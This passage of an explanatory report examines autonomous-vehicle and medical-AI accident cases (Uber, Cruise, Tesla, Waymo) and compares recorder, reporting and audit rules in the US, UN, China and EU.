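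Even a complete count of injuries doesn't give a rate without a denominator, such as the number of people who used the device. The 57 US injuries in the Abbott case amount to one for every 53,000 affected sensors. Each sensor lasts about two weeks, so a person uses around 25 a year, which works out to one reported injury for every 2,100 years of wearing affected sensors. The true rate is higher if many of the 3 million sensors were still unused when Abbott issued the warning.

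The Utah figures have a similar problem. Nonalgorithmic cites data that journalists obtained from the state, covering 2,317 renewal requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or under 26 percent, yet it recommended renewal for 72 percent in the first five months. Many patients may have abandoned their requests before the AI reached a decision, and the 72 percent figure may exclude those requests.

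In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. That is about 2 percent if physicians reviewed 600 renewals, and more than 4 percent if they reviewed only 300.

The hospital pump data from Souza and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they include the number of infusions but not what happened to the patients. Following up a random sample of patients would give both the number of patients checked and the number harmed. If Utah reached 300 randomly chosen patients after their renewals ran out and none had been harmed, the sampling rule described earlier would put the rate of harm below about 1 percent.

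## What accident investigations show

Investigators who study a single event in depth can often find out why a check failed, which is rarely clear from crash and injury counts. Logs, video and interviews can show what action the software proposed, what could have stopped it and why nothing did.

### A one-second delay before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

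Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. At the hardest braking the software allowed, 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 28 metres to stop.

The software then classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell from them that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. For most of the approach it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk.

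The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It still did not brake, because Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. During the delay, the software was supposed to confirm the hazard or find a way around it, and the operator could take over. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently.

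When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg. Immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 7 m/s (16 mph), though it would not have prevented the collision. This estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up force. When the delay ended, the car was about 4 metres away, and it hit her at 39 mph.

Auto GCAS, the fighter-jet system, also waits to avoid false alarms, but only while a recovery is still possible. Uber's delay lasted one second no matter how close the hazard was. After that delay, the system did not brake hard if braking could reduce the harm but not prevent it.

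Two other protections failed. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had spent much of the trip looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

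Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking about half a second later. This is good evidence that Uber had corrected the errors in this case, but the engineers knew the case when they revised the software.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

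Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the data. They published their findings in January 2024. The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. A camera on the left of the car showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her.

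The proposed action here was itself a fallback. Cruise had made pulling over the response to minor collisions because it is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane. Nothing tested whether this pull-over was safe. An adequate test would have kept the car still unless it could establish that nobody was under or against the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind.

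The investigation also covered what Cruise told regulators. Staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials, they relied on a video to show what had happened and did not describe the dragging aloud. Connection problems sometimes interrupted the video. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, also omitted the dragging.

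Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise employees had set out to deceive, but it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine to resolve a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report. The car's log was complete enough to reconstruct the event, but regulators lacked an accurate account because they relied on Cruise to provide it.

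### Crash data on Tesla's servers

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The driver was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. He had bent down to look for a dropped phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed.

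The evidence in this case comes from a lawsuit in which the family's lawyers asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded around the crash. For years Tesla said it could not find the data. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had uploaded a file to Tesla shortly after the crash, and Tesla located its copy. The company denied hiding the file and said it had failed to find it because of mistakes.

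The plaintiffs argued that the recovered data showed Autopilot had detected the parked car and a person but had neither braked nor warned the driver in time. Tesla answered that a driver who presses the accelerator has taken control, and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash. In August 2025 a jury assigned one third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

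A verdict decides who must pay, so it is weaker evidence about the technical cause than an engineering report. The dispute over the data is more informative for an auditor. The record survived, but for years only the company facing the claim had access to it. If a copy had not been recovered, the jury might have decided the case without it.

### School buses and a wrong answer

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to make room while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

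In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's monitoring found an event on the same date, possibly the same one. Its engineers identified the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events.

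Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars. The update changed the cars' priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus ranked above getting out of its way. The December recall was a formal notice of this repair and did not change the cars any further.

By then the repair appeared incomplete. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five violations in November after a software update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when pupils were arriving and leaving, and Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether the company would comply and whether it planned a recall.

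In another case in Austin, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The NTSB describes a clear, dry morning and a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. After stopping, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no collision.

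The car almost certainly had the November software, because it used Waymo's fifth-generation system and Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated every affected car by 17 November. The NTSB has not confirmed this. The car stopped and stayed stopped until it received the answer, so if it had the update, the repair may have worked as intended before a different failure led to the same violation.

Remote assistance acts as a runtime check when a car waits for an answer before it moves. In this case the check made the outcome worse, because the car would have broken no law by waiting. The NTSB has not said why the worker answered "No". Possible reasons include an unclear image, too little time or a misunderstanding of the question, and each would need a different remedy.

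Waymo could also reasonably let one worker keep the car stopped but require two to release it, because a wrong "Yes" makes a passenger wait briefly, while a wrong "No" sends a car past children. If each worker wrongly said "No" once in 100 cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. They would both be wrong much more often if they were looking at the same poor image.

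School Bus Fleet reported human error as the cause, but the NTSB's March account is preliminary and does not state a probable cause. The board is also examining an event two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Its investigation covers why a car would need a person's input about a bus with strobing lights and two extended stop arms in daylight, and why that person's answer was wrong.

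In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the violations. Waymo would need to change its procedures for remote workers if many involved remote assistance, or repair the software again if the cars moved off by themselves.

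### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to help its cars recognize closures and respond to them better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

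Waymo said the entries in May happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. A monitor fails if the closure is unrecognised, just as it did with the old map in the warehouse. If the state estimate includes the closure, the monitor can block a trajectory into the closed lane, but only if its rules rank the closure above the other hazard. An absolute ban on entering closed lanes could also be dangerous, for example if a lorry had stopped across every open lane.

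Waymo's first report of the defect to NHTSA, on 17 June, promised only general improvements, but the 2 July version listed specific changes. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance, and gave remote workers more ability to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

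The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo listed eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one event, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates this event to 5 November, but it may be the same one that Waymo listed as three entries on 9 November.

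According to Potter, a Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 on 6 November. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police slow all lanes by driving in front of the traffic. The car went briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer in effect acted as the runtime check by swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) said the new events came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that, to resume them in California, Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency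 scenes and other complex conditions.

A week later, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until the remedy is ready. This measure is crude, but unlike the software fix in June, it does not depend on the cars recognising a closure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway events.

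The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that prompted it. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

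### Comparing the causes

The table sorts the cases by cause. "Human check" means a driver, operator or remote worker who could have prevented the event.

| Case | Wrong state estimate | Missing or badly ranked rule | Harmful fallback | Human check failed | Incomplete repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes, too weak | Yes | |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Tesla, 2019 | Disputed | Disputed | | Yes | |
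| Waymo and buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Waymo and buses, 12 January 2026 | Possibly | | | Yes | Under investigation |
| Waymo and freeways, spring 2026 | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Waymo and freeways, autumn 2026 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | | | Yes |

The software's state estimate was wrong in most of the cases, often because it had dropped something the software had already detected. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's path each time it reclassified her. Cruise's software lost track of a woman the car had just hit. The collision that led to Waymo's recall over hand signals may be another example, because the officer's instruction still applied while the officer was out of sight. A monitor could test for this directly by rejecting any state estimate that drops a nearby person or an active instruction without a reason, such as sensor data showing that the person walked away.

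Badly ranked rules are harder to find in advance, because each rule makes sense by itself. Cars should keep out of a school bus's way and stop for it when its lights are flashing. Hobbs and colleagues described the same difficulty with the aircraft that could not avoid the ground without leaving its permitted airspace. The school bus case also shows that an old conflict between rules can stay hidden until a software update elsewhere exposes it. A test of the changed prediction software alone could have shown an improvement even though the whole car had become less safe.

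A correct state estimate doesn't guarantee the right response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May 2026 recall of cars that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The cars had detected that the lane might be impassable, so more accurate sensors would not have corrected the fault.

In the cases where a person was the last protection, that person had a hard task or poor support. Uber's operator had to stay alert through long uneventful periods, and Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The worker in Michigan had to judge a street in Texas through a screen. People can still be useful checks, since Uber's operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But the cases suggest that a company should test a human check as carefully as it tests software, for example with the planted errors described earlier.

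People are sometimes hurt even when every component works. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school. Education Week (2026) reports that she had minor injuries. Waymo told Reuters that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

Those two speeds allow a simple counterfactual. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that stops just in time must have started at no more than

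√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

so driving about 1 mph slower would probably have avoided the contact, provided that the girl had run in the same way. An investigator could therefore ask whether the car needed a stricter rule about speed beside parked vehicles at school times. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

### Why cases do not give rates

One well-documented event can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happens, but it is little evidence of how often the failure will occur. When Cruise recalled its cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. One event in that distance gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million.

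Which events investigators hear about also depends on how violations are detected. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars when Atlanta's schools had recorded six. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone noticing. If cameras caught 90 percent of violations and bystanders caught 10 percent, a city with cameras would report nine times as many violations as a city that relied on bystanders, even if the same number occurred in both.

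Koopman also roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. This may be right, but the comparison requires counting human violations the same way as Waymo's. Five human drivers passed the same bus on the morning of 12 January, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. Waymo also considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but neither comparison changes what the company has to repair.

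NHTSA's finding that most of the school bus violations came after the fix is also easy to misread, because the violation rate could still have fallen. Suppose there were two violations a week in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 0.7 a week in the next 30 school weeks. That would be 16 violations before the fix and 21 after, even though the weekly rate fell by about two thirds. A growing fleet could hide a real improvement in the same way. The fix would still be incomplete, but that is a different problem from having no effect.

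A period without citations can make a system look safer than it is. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations go uncited if no camera or police officer records them.

Counting events also overstates the evidence when many cars run the same software. The 13 freeway entries in the spring happened on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. If seven cars entered because the software misread the same closure, those entries are closer to one failure than to seven independent ones. Because entries can cluster like this, the company may be able to prevent repeats by warning the rest of the fleet to avoid a stretch of road once one car has entered a closed lane there, even before anyone knows why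 it did.

Crash rates from past driving can miss faults introduced by new software. Koopman notes that if the school bus violations were new in autumn 2025, the miles that Waymo's cars had driven before then did not predict them, because the cars had been running different software. Waymo's recall report supports this, since it traces the behaviour to the August release. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. Those miles were good evidence about ordinary collisions, but they could not reveal a fault that Waymo introduced a month later.

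## Which records the law requires, and who may see them

The law can help an auditor by requiring a company to keep records and by giving someone outside the company a right to see them. Rules often do only one of these. In the Tesla case, for example, the car had recorded and uploaded the data, but the family's lawyers had to fight to get it.

### Two recorders in one car

Most new cars have an *event data recorder*, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. US federal rules set a standard for these recorders but do not require carmakers to install them.

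A *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) logs what the driving software did and when control passed between the software and the driver. Doherty (2021) describes how a UN working group distinguished the DSSAD from the crash recorder and wrote the first DSSAD rules for automated lane keeping. The table compares the crash recorder in UN Regulation 160, the lane-keeping recorder in Regulation 157 and the recorder planned for all automated driving in Regulation 185.

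| | Crash recorder (R160) | Lane-keeping recorder (R157) | Automated-driving recorder (R185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or an airbag or similar device fires | System turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, fails severely, or detects a collision | Similar events, plus leaving the permitted driving conditions |
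| Contents | Speed, braking, accelerator and restraints, from about 5 seconds before the crash to a fraction of a second after | Type of event, reason, date, time to within a second, software version | Time-stamped events; for collisions, also vehicle motion, sensor information and camera images |
| Retention | Until a later event overwrites it, but airbag crashes stay locked | Newest entries replace the oldest; guideline of 2,500 entries, or six months' use | A defined period |

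The crash recorder's trigger suits collisions between vehicles. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1.7 km/h. Even with hard braking, the car's speed would change by about 6 km/h within 0.15 seconds, which might be too little to trigger the recorder. Regulation 160 also excludes the date, time and location from the record, so investigators need other evidence to match a record to a crash.

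A carmaker does not have to add a sensor just to fill a field in the crash record. But if an existing sensor has failed, the recorder must record the failure, according to the text on EUR-Lex. An investigator can then tell a failed sensor from a true reading of zero.

The lane-keeping recorder can show that the software prompted the driver to take over at 14:03:07, but not what was on the road. The guideline for its storage is 2,500 entries in six months, or about 14 a day. A robotaxi that made 50 entries a day would reach 2,500 in 50 days and then start overwriting them.

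The newer recorder is much more useful for finding causes. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists fallback responses among the events the recorder must log. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group also agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. In the Uber crash, radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so such a recording would have covered the time from detection to impact.

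The group has also approved definitions for "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). If the record holds both the images and the objects the software detected, an auditor can check whether the software misread the scene. But GlobalAutoRegs notes that in March 2026 the group was still discussing what recording near misses would involve and how it would help safety. So if the runtime check rejected a dangerous trajectory and no fallback or collision followed, there would probably be no record of it.

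### Audits or pass/fail tests

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the new rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and gave countries six months from its notice to object. A parallel global regulation is meant for countries, such as the United States and China, that do not use the UN's system of mutually recognised approvals. It binds American companies only if the United States adopts it in its own rules.

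The new UN rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case, accept audits of how they manage safety, and report "critical and significant occurrences" once their cars are in use, according to Connected Automated Driving. The rules rely more on these duties than on pass/fail tests, according to the forum's records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

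The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from cars in use.

US regulators prefer tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency wanted objective standards so that a manufacturer could "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complied. NHTSA aims to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends.

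A fixed test treats all companies alike, but it covers only situations that someone thought of. An audit can examine how a company checks each software update, though its value depends on the auditor's skill and access. Waymo's school bus fault appeared after an update, which is a reason to examine that process. A good school bus test might also have caught the fault, but only if Waymo had repeated the test after the update.

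### Crash reports in the United States

The main federal duty is to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes of automated cars and cars with Level 2 driver assistance if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit. For automated cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The penalty for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

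The order does not require a car to record anything, and it defines a crash as physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The order therefore did not cover incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses or entered closed lanes without touching anything. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them another way.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency replaced the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes with a five-day one. The old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though NHTSA often took several days to follow up. This and other changes cut the estimated burden on companies from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

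Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, objects that the duty begins only when a company receives notice of a crash. Ford collected data from cars using its BlueCruise driver assistance but had not designed the system to send crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of one in Philadelphia from NTSB investigators a month after it happened. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to have a duty to identify and report crashes.

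The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, wants a narrower order. It points out that about half of new vehicles now offer a form of Level 2 assistance, and that companies must check every crash they hear about to see whether it must be reported. It proposes dropping Level 2 reports altogether and shortening the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rule on driver assistance.

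The shorter window would miss some crashes that matter. A car travelling at 30 m/s might crash 10 seconds, or 300 metres, after its system hands control to a distracted driver. The handover might still have caused the crash, but the company would not have to report it.

The alliance also complains that the reports lack mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them. That is true, and it is why the IIHS researchers could not assess Cruise or Zoox. Requiring companies to report mileage would solve the problem, while dropping reports would leave even less to analyse.

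California goes further than the federal order by requiring a record. Its vehicle code requires automated cars to store sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

### China's recorders

China has a mandatory national standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It covers what the recorder must store, how investigators read the data, and how well the recorder must resist tampering and crashes.

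Local rules can require longer recordings. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on intelligent vehicles requires at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident or failure, including video from inside and outside the car, and companies must keep the data for at least 30 days. The 2021 national rules for road tests also set 90 seconds but required companies to keep the data for a year. A 90-second record is more likely than a shorter one to include an early mistake, such as a wrong answer from a remote worker, but it also captures far more of what passengers and bystanders were doing.

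China is also preparing a wider safety regulation. Its representative told the UN group that the regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Insulin systems in the United States

The FDA reviews automated insulin systems before companies can sell them and attaches *special controls*, which are conditions for a particular type of device. One of these conditions is that the controller keep the log of commands and confirmations described at the start. A 2019 rule sets similar conditions for pumps that take commands from another company's controller. The pump must record all insulin delivered, commands received, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. It must also keep treatment safe when the connection fails, which in effect requires a fallback.

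Having two logs helps locate errors when different companies make the controller and the pump. If the controller's log shows a command for 0.3 units and the pump's log shows that it received a command for 3, the error arose between them. The pump rule requires the record to last for "an adequate period", long enough for an audit, but sets no number of days. The record is also meant for sharing information with the makers of connected devices. FDA can inspect a manufacturer's records, but the rule gives patients no right to the log.

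FDA's adverse-event rule applies to medical devices generally. Manufacturers must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would likely cause either if it happened again within 30 days of learning of it. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, and reporting is optional for patients. FDA publishes the reports after removing personal details and trade secrets.

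This rule is broader than NHTSA's crash order because it also requires reports of malfunctions. If a pump kept running briefly after a command to stop but the patient was unharmed, the manufacturer might still have to report it.

Since December 2022, US law has also allowed FDA to approve a plan for later changes to a device's AI software along with the device itself. This *predetermined change control plan* includes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and an assessment of the risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

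For example, a plan might let a company retrain its glucose predictor if the new version causes no more low readings than the old one in a fixed test. A change to the dose limits would need separate approval unless the plan covered it. The plan requires tests before release, not before each dose, and those tests can miss faults they were not designed to detect. Utah's staged review requires physicians to approve some prescriptions in advance, but the requirement comes from agreements between the state and individual companies.

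### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of those duties, as explained in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Five sets of provisions matter most for checks and audits:

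- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor its use.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system, override its output and stop it.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance after sale.
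- Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died.

These articles describe the purpose of a log in more detail than its contents. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A warehouse robot's log might therefore satisfy the Act without recording the age of the robot's map, unless a technical standard or another law required it. Similarly, Article 14 requires that someone be able to intervene, but it requires two people to approve an action beforehand only in the case of remote biometric identification.

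These provisions largely do not apply to cars. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Vehicle law therefore governs an automated car's recorder, and the six-month rule for logs does not apply to it directly.

Medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, including automated insulin systems, remain under the Act. However, the 2026 amendments let the Commission limit how the Act applies where other product laws contain similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Manufacturers will report injuries under the EU's medical device regulation, which already sets deadlines of 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 days for deaths. For these devices, Article 73 of the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

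The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct application, leaving the Commission to add requirements under the Machinery Regulation. That regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires software that performs a safety function to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for a year, and national authorities can request it to check whether the machine complies. For a robot's safety monitor, this rule is more specific than Article 12, and its retention period is twice the Act's minimum.

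### What each regime requires

| Rules | Check before action | Record | Outside review | Report | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU crash recorder | No | Yes | Vehicle approval | No | National authorities, for accident research |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Fallback | Yes | Approval and safety-management audit | Yes | Authorised parties; the driver can see when the system was on |
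| US crash-reporting order | No | No | No | Yes | NHTSA; the public, except for redactions |
| China's recorder standard | No | Yes | Vehicle approval | No | Investigators; no right for victims in the standard |
| US insulin device controls | Fallback | Yes | FDA review before sale | Under the adverse-event rule | FDA and makers of connected devices |
| US adverse-event rule | No | Files on reported events | FDA inspection | Yes | FDA; the public, except for redactions |
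| EU AI Act, for medical devices (from August 2028) | People must be able to intervene | Yes | Assessment before sale | Injuries under device law | Authorities, on request |

None of these regimes requires a separate monitor to approve each proposed action. A manufacturer may need one to convince an approval authority, but the authority would judge the whole system. The UN rules and the EU's approval rules for automated vehicles both provide for audits of how a car company manages safety, but neither covers American fleets.

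### Privacy, trade secrets and outside access

A recorder that stores times and camera images can reveal where someone travels and who was walking past. European law limits this risk by barring crash recorders from storing anything that identifies the car or its owner. By contrast, the draft UN guidance for automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets investigators retrieve the data through a publicly documented interface and lets drivers see on a screen when the system was on. Data-protection rules still limit who sees the times.

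Limiting access to records is usually better than leaving the time out of them, because without the time nobody may be able to show whether the driver or the software was in control. Once images exist, police or employers may want them for other purposes. Keeping only short recordings, which the car overwrites unless something happens, reduces that risk and still gives crash investigators most of what they need.

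In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes crash-recorder data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations. The law covers the recorder in the car but not the files the car sends to its manufacturer, which were the files that mattered in the Tesla case.

Companies can claim trade secrecy for three parts of an NHTSA crash report: the name of the software version, whether the car was within its permitted driving conditions, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Researchers need the software version to tell whether an update made cars safer. The version name reveals little about how the software works, so the case for hiding it seems weak.

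Source code and detailed sensor logs are harder to publish. Falco and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine AI systems much as accountants audit company finances, using yes-or-no questions. The auditors would see confidential material that the public would not. Falco and colleagues also want companies to report accidents and near misses anonymously to a public database. They point out that airlines report individual incidents voluntarily and that the public sees only the combined analysis. Anonymity would be difficult for driverless cars, because in many cities a report could have come from only one or two companies.

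An auditor with full legal access may still find the evidence split among several companies. For example, a warehouse operator might hold a robot's map, the manufacturer its motor data, and an AI company the version of the model that planned the route. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* therefore recommends that contracts specify who keeps evidence, who can test the system and who must help after an incident. It also says that records may need to include the proposed action and the safety layer's decision.

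The AI Act lets authorities request logs but gives an injured worker no right to them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, partly fills this gap. If the worker shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this.

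A disclosure order works only if the evidence still exists. If the AI Act's six-month minimum were the only retention rule, a company whose robot injured a worker in January could lawfully delete the log in July, before the worker's lawyer first asked for it in September.
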